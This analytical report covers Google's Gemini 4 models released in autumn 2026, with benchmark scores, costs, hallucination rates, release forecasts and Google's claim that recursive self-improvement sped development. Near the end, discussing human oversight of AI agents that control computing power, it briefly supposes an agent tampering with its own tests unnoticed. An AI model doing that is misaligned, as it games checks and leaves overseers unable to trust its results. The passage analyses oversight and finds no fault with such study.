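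Google also chose which competitors to include. For the October release it published a similar table with 19 rows, of which Argon led 13, tied one and trailed in five, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026). An AI system writes that site's articles, so its counts deserve some caution, and the article acknowledges that the news site Mashable counted slightly differently. It also reports that Google itself produced Argon's score in ten of the rows, and that the chart left out Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of Argon's closest competitors, which Anthropic had released about two weeks earlier. On the Vals Index, an outside ranking that Google cited, Argon was first with 68.90 and Sonnet 5.5 second with 67.04. Argon would still have led that comparison if the chart had included Sonnet 5.5, but it would have lost others.

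### Artificial Analysis' measurements

Artificial Analysis published its test results on 30 September, before the public could use the model, so it must have had early access, presumably from Google. But it chose and ran the tests itself and used the same ones for every company, which makes its results much better evidence than Google's table.

Its main measure, the Intelligence Index, combines several benchmarks into one number. The version it used for Argon had ten:

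| Area | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Office and professional work | AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf |
| Programming and command-line work | Terminal-Bench 4.0, SciCode |
| Difficult academic questions and research physics | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt |
| Factual knowledge, and admitting ignorance | AA-Omniscience |
| Reasoning over long documents | AA-LCR |

It is harder to make a model look good on an index like this than on a list of hand-picked benchmarks, but the index doesn't show where the model is strong or weak. If all ten benchmarks counted equally, a ten-point gain on one would raise the index by only one point, so a one-point difference between two models could easily come from a single benchmark.

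Argon scored 53, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous flagship. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 12 points behind Argon. Artificial Analysis concluded that Google was again one of the top three laboratories. The table compares Argon with OpenAI's two newest models, each at its highest setting.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 53 | 53 | 52 |
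| Average cost per task | $1.99, later $3.98 | $3.26 | about $0.74 |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 51% | 54% |
| AA-Omniscience score | 42 | 43 | 42 |

Argon was a frontier model by this measure, so Google's description of it in September was fair, but it did not put Google clearly ahead of anyone. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both entered the index in first place, which Argon did not do. Argon's page at Artificial Analysis ranks it eighth of 223. This is compatible with Google being third among laboratories, because the index lists a model several times if it has several settings for how long it reasons.

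Argon's rank depended partly on its release date. Artificial Analysis reported that in early September the highest score on a slightly older version of the index was 53, shared by Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Argon would probably have tied for first if Google had released it four weeks earlier.

Argon costs more to run than its token prices suggest. It produced an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra. At Google's standard price, Argon's output costs about $1.24 per task, against $1.35 for Astra, which removes nearly all of its price advantage. Once input is included, Argon costs about a fifth more than Astra. Argon was therefore cheaper only with the introductory discount, which Google had guaranteed for just a month. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower than Argon and cost less than 40% as much, even with Argon's discount, so it was probably the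 better buy for many businesses.

Argon's clearest advantage was that it guessed less. The hallucination rate covers the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and gives the share of them on which it offered a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Out of 100 questions in AA-Omniscience, the published rates imply roughly these results:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
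|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |

The two models have close overall scores because subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives almost the same total for both. Astra answered more questions correctly, but about 23% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 13% of Argon's. Someone who has to check every answer anyway might prefer Astra. Argon suits an automated process in which nobody checks the answers, as long as the process can handle "I don't know" as the response to two in five questions. Argon also answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro had, so its score on this test improved only because it declined to answer more often and gave fewer wrong answers.

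The agent results bear most directly on Google's troubles earlier in the year, because agent tasks were the area that had held back Gemini 3.5 Pro. Argon completed 57% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three competitors still scored higher: Astra completed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 60%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Google's October chart left out, completed 64%.

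Argon came first on Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench with 78%, seven points ahead of Sonnet 5.5. Google had reported 51.3% for Argon on the original. The two versions evidently differ a good deal, so their scores aren't comparable. But Argon led on both, which makes its lead in this kind of work more believable than either result alone.

In AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office assignments, Argon met 65% of the graders' criteria, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded. Its rating for presentation was much lower than its rating for analysis. One would expect this unevenness from a model early in its post-training, though a finished model can have it too.

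Argon's 53 can't be compared with scores from later in the autumn, because Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of the index by 28 October, when it published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The new version has nine benchmarks. The company dropped three old ones, including SciCode, added two harder tests of programming and science, and made some of the others more difficult.

### The release forecasts

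Argon was early compared with the forecasts that 9to5Google and FutureSearch made before the interview. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* gives the full range of dates, where each percentile is the chance of a release by that date.

| Forecast | Date | Days after the actual release |
|---|---|---|
| 9to5Google | November or December 2026 | 19 to 79 |
| FutureSearch, 10th percentile | 15 March 2027 | 153 |
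| FutureSearch, 25th percentile | 1 May 2027 | 200 |
| FutureSearch, 50th percentile | 15 June 2027 | 245 |
| FutureSearch, 75th percentile | 1 October 2027 | 353 |
| FutureSearch, 90th percentile | 15 February 2028 | 490 |

A good forecaster should see one event in ten arrive before the 10th percentile, so a single early release doesn't discredit FutureSearch's method. The size of the error is harder to excuse, because FutureSearch had treated an autumn release as close to impossible. Its 10th percentile was 92 days before its middle estimate, and the release came 153 days before the 10th percentile.

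The forecast assumed a doubtful pre-training start date of 21 July, as well as normal timelines for testing and disruption inside Google. Pre-training may well have begun earlier, but that can't account for the whole error. If Google began on 1 May and the rest of the forecast stayed the same, the middle estimate would move to late March 2027 and the 10th percentile to 24 December 2026, still ten weeks too late. Pre-training would have had to begin in mid-February, the same month Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, to bring even the 10th percentile forward to 13 October.

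General availability came only 20 days after Kavukcuoglu described early post-training, so the later stages must also have gone much faster than FutureSearch assumed. Google tested the model while still refining it, and finished the guardrails while defenders were already using it. A forecast that adds up the normal length of each stage will be far too long when a company runs the stages at the same time.

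The assumption about disruption was reasonable, given Google's missed dates and the departures. FutureSearch extended the late end of its range to allow a 15% chance that organisational delays would push the release past 2027. But it counted Google's troubles only as a cause of delay, when they also gave Google a strong reason to hurry.

On 23 September, Kavukcuoglu disclosed that Google had decided to release a version before post-training was complete. Neither forecast could include this decision, and it was the most useful part of his statement for anyone trying to guess the date.

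FutureSearch asked about the flagship version of Gemini 4. Argon was an early version, but it was the most capable model Google sold on 13 October, so it fits the usual meaning of "flagship". Even the stronger Carbon, which became generally available on 10 November, came 125 days before FutureSearch's 10th percentile.

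## The updates that followed

In September, Kavukcuoglu promised quick updates after the first version of Gemini 4, but did not say how many or when. Google had released three more models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, by 18 November. At the end of that month, he said the updates had come quickly because AI systems had helped to build the models.

| Model | First outside users | General availability | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Intelligence Index |
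|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | $4 / $20 | about 51 |
| Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | $4 / $20 | 60 |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | 12 November | $1.50 / $7.50 | 54 |
| Neon | 18 November | 18 November | $3 / $15 | 61 |

These prices apply from 1 December. Until then, Argon and Carbon cost half as much. The scores are on version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, and three come from a chart that Google published with Neon. Willison (2026), a programmer who tries out new models on his blog, reproduced the chart. It leaves out Argon, but Artificial Analysis put Carbon nine points above Argon, so Argon would score about 51 on this version.

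### Carbon

Google recommends Carbon for the hardest long projects and for deep research. Cyber defenders had Carbon for 13 days before Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, opened it to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that consumers needed an AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States.

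Carbon is the closest of the three to an ordinary update. It arrived four weeks after Argon at the same price and was considerably better. It took first place on the index on 28 October. Less than eight weeks earlier, according to Fortune, Google's best model had ranked tenth, and Meta's AI chief had mocked the company by posting "gemini who?" But Google probably lost the lead before most customers could use Carbon, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis ranks first, the day before Carbon's general release.

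Google justified charging the same price for Argon and Carbon by saying that Argon responds faster and uses fewer tokens per turn. Willison's usual test, which has a model write code to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, only partly supports this. Argon finished sooner than Carbon at all three reasoning levels, but it used 15% fewer tokens only at the high level. It used about the same number at medium and 11% more at low. Each result came from a single drawing, so the small differences mean little, but a business that chose Argon to save tokens would have been wise to measure the saving on its own work.

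### Hydrogen

In *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the next model as fast and cost-efficient, for everyday tasks and agents. Google suggests pairing it with a bigger model such as Carbon, which could design a program for Hydrogen to code and test.

Hydrogen was the first Gemini 4 model that people could use for free. Google put it in the free version of the Gemini app, in Search and in the free tier of its API. Most of the app's users therefore first got Gemini 4 on 12 November, 50 days after Kavukcuoglu's interview. That date still fits "well before the end of the year", though less clearly than Argon's.

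At launch, Hydrogen cost only 25% less per token than Carbon and Argon, because those two were still at half price. From December, when they return to full price, the difference is 62.5%. Willison gives 75%, which is an arithmetic error. Hydrogen is still expensive for a small model. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both cost $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, a fifteenth of Hydrogen's price, so a company with a million emails to sort would have little reason to choose Hydrogen.

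Hydrogen, Google's cheapest Gemini 4 model, scored 54, about three points above Argon, the flagship Google had announced six weeks earlier. Hydrogen and Neon have an extra reasoning level, xhigh, which Carbon lacks, and Google's score for Neon is from that level. If Hydrogen's score is too, the model reasoned for much longer to reach it. In Willison's test, going from high to xhigh raised Hydrogen's output from 5,311 tokens to 31,477 and the cost of one drawing from 4 cents to nearly 24. Argon's drawing at the high level had cost 17 cents at the model's introductory price. Customers therefore probably can't get both Hydrogen's low cost and its best performance on the same task.

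### Neon

Neon sits between Hydrogen and Carbon. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) offered it for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost, to both AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. Like Hydrogen, it went to the public without a limited release first, but Google kept a separate cyber version under tighter control, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026).

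Neon came third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored one point higher than Carbon, which Google still calls its strongest model. A Flash model similarly beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in the summer. This time the gap is too small to mean much, and Neon had the advantage of the extra reasoning level. That level also delays the first token by about 56 seconds, according to Voss (2026) in *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost*.

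The coding-agent result matters most for Google, since weakness in that area had held back Gemini 3.5 Pro. Voss reports that Neon led Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents with 58.6. Artificial Analysis itself described Neon as level with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, at about half the cost per task. A narrow lead would fit both descriptions. Google had gone from clearly behind in coding to roughly level in about four months.

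Two other benchmarks allow a comparison with Argon. On AutomationBench, Google reported 51.3% for Argon at the end of September and 56.3% for Neon seven weeks later, which put Neon first. On the Vals Index, where Argon had led in October, Neon came second.

Neon's price per token is a poor guide to what a task costs. It was 50% higher than Carbon's in November and 25% lower from December. But even at November prices, Willison's drawing at the high level cost 14.6 cents with Neon and 20.3 cents with Carbon, because Neon used fewer than half as many tokens. Google puts Neon's cost per task 32% below Carbon's at the default setting. If Google used November prices, the saving rises to about 66% once Carbon's price doubles. If it used December prices, Neon cost 36% more per task than Carbon in November. One drawing is weak evidence, but it suggests that Google used November prices.

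### Five weeks or seven

Faisal counts four models in five weeks, from Argon's general availability on 13 October to Neon's release on 18 November (36 days). Other reports count four models in seven weeks, starting from Argon's announcement on 30 September (49 days). Both counts are right, but the second is a fairer measure of Google's work because people outside Google already had access to Argon on 30 September.

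The gaps between the models are more informative than either total. Measured from the first day outsiders had access to each model, the gaps were 28, 15 and 6 days.

Google was already releasing models faster before Gemini 4. It released four Flash models in the 106 days from 19 May to 2 September, with gaps of 63, 23 and 20 days, according to the launch dates and Google DeepMind's model cards. Each Flash model replaced the one before it, while Carbon and Hydrogen are sold side by side to different customers, so part of the faster release rate for Gemini 4 reflects a wider range of products. Only three of the four models raised Google's best score, and Neon raised it by one point.

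Fast updates also create problems for customers. Google did not include Argon in the line-up it showed on 18 November, five weeks after the model's general release, and Willison remarked that the Neon announcement "pretends that Argon doesn't exist". A company that had spent October testing Argon for its own software had to decide in November whether to start again.

The releases continued on 2 December, when Google announced Gemini 4 Live, a model for spoken conversation, and Gemini 4 Live Translate, which interprets speech between more than 70 languages. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's posts, gives Gemini 4 Live's response time as 0.39 seconds, down from more than a second for Gemini 3.8 Live, and its score on a test of voice agents as 79.6%, up from 65.1%. The model card for Gemini 3.8 Live is dated 24 September, so Google replaced that model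 within about ten weeks. Helium, a rumoured Gemini 4 model, did not appear in Google's round-up of the family, published at about the same time.

### Whether the four share a base model

Google has not disclosed how big any of the four models is or whether they share a base model. Its cards for older models did name the model each was based on, and a similar line in a card for Carbon or Neon would largely settle whether the four share one.

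Speed offers a clue in the meantime. A larger model usually needs more calculation for each token, so it runs more slowly on the same chips. Dividing the tokens in Willison's drawings by the time each took gives these speeds, in tokens per second:

| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 97 | 98 | 81 |
| Argon | 126 | 121 | 115 |
| Neon | 116 | 145 | 136 |
| Hydrogen | 300 | 233 | 280 |

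Hydrogen is very probably a smaller model, because it is so much faster. Google may have trained it to imitate one of the larger ones or pre-trained it separately. Carbon and Argon are harder to tell apart. Carbon was 20% to 30% slower, perhaps because it is somewhat bigger or because Google's servers were busier when Willison tried it. Their identical price suggests that they cost Google about the same to run, so the simplest guess is still that they share a base model and Carbon had more post-training. Neon could belong with either group.

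### The Financial Times interview

The Financial Times published an interview with Kavukcuoglu on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build better ones, a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities and said it had contributed to the faster launch schedule. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) uses "significant" instead of "major". How much of the improvement he attributed to it is unclear from either word.

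Faisal writes that the AI systems help researchers design the structure of a new model, tune its settings, generate training data and find bugs. This list is part of an explanation of the term, so it may come more from the reporter than from Kavukcuoglu. It is plausible, especially the part about training data, because an AI system that could write coding tasks for reinforcement learning, or find loopholes in existing ones, would speed up the work Google was doing that autumn.

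Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) goes further, reporting that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. An agent with its own share of the chips can make some of the decisions about what to try that a coding assistant leaves to the researcher. If it chooses badly, it wastes computing power, which Google is short of.

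Kavukcuoglu said people would keep oversight of the process, and he did not claim that the loop could run without them. Faisal's summary is that Google will never fully drop human oversight, but "fully" allows for very different amounts of it. A researcher who approves every experiment and a manager who reads a weekly summary of the agents' work both exercise oversight, but the manager would be much less likely to notice an agent tampering with its own tests.

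### How much self-improvement explains

Google published no measurement of how much AI systems had contributed. The closest evidence is the finding in its October report that Argon did not significantly accelerate AI research overall. That finding weakens Kavukcuoglu's explanation most for Argon itself, because the systems that helped build it were mostly older and weaker models, along with unfinished versions of Gemini 4. If Argon did not significantly speed up research, those systems probably had not either. The explanation is more plausible for Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, since Google's staff had Argon to help with those.

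Going by the release dates, the time for four models fell from 106 days to 49. If AI assistance alone were responsible, it would have more than doubled the pace, and an effect that large should have been obvious in October. It would also raise the question of whether a model had reached the critical capability level for accelerating AI research in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google can hardly attribute most of the speed to self-improvement and also maintain that the acceleration is insignificant.

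Google also has a financial reason to favour this explanation. Efrati, in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on AI. Investors funding that spending would like to hear that self-improvement has begun to work. But Google was already discussing the idea before the autumn. In May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis said that all the leading laboratories were focused on it and predicted clear gains in the speed of research.

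More ordinary causes can explain much of what happened. Much of the jump from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Argon, 23 points on the older version of the index, most likely came from the new base model. Google could test this by giving the old and new base models the same short post-training and publishing both scores. If Argon and Carbon share a base model, its improvement does much less to explain why Carbon beat Argon four weeks later.

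Further post-training is the most obvious possible explanation for that improvement. On 23 September, Kavukcuoglu had described the work as at an early stage, and models tend to improve fastest in the first weeks of post-training. Plotting the scores of successive checkpoints against the computing power used for each would help explain the gains. If the line runs smoothly from Argon to Carbon, Google needed only more time and chips. If the same amount of computing power produced a bigger improvement in late October than in September, the methods had improved, and the next question would be whether people or AI systems had improved them.

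Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon all became generally available within nine days in November. No laboratory trains a flagship-class model from start to finish in six days, so Google must have worked on them at the same time and then released them one by one. Artificial Analysis headlined its post on Neon "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence", which is true of the releases but may not be true of the research. The dates on which Google finished training each model would show whether the research sped up too. If Hydrogen was ready in October and Google held it back, the short gap before Neon reflects the launch schedule.

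AI systems could have helped with any of this, so self-improvement is compatible with the other explanations, even though those compete with each other. It probably contributed, but less than the new base model and the extra post-training. Google could measure its contribution by giving AI agents to some research teams but not to others working on similar projects, then comparing how long each group took to reach the same score. Both groups would need the same total computing power, including whatever the agents used. Otherwise the agents would look productive just because their teams had more chips.
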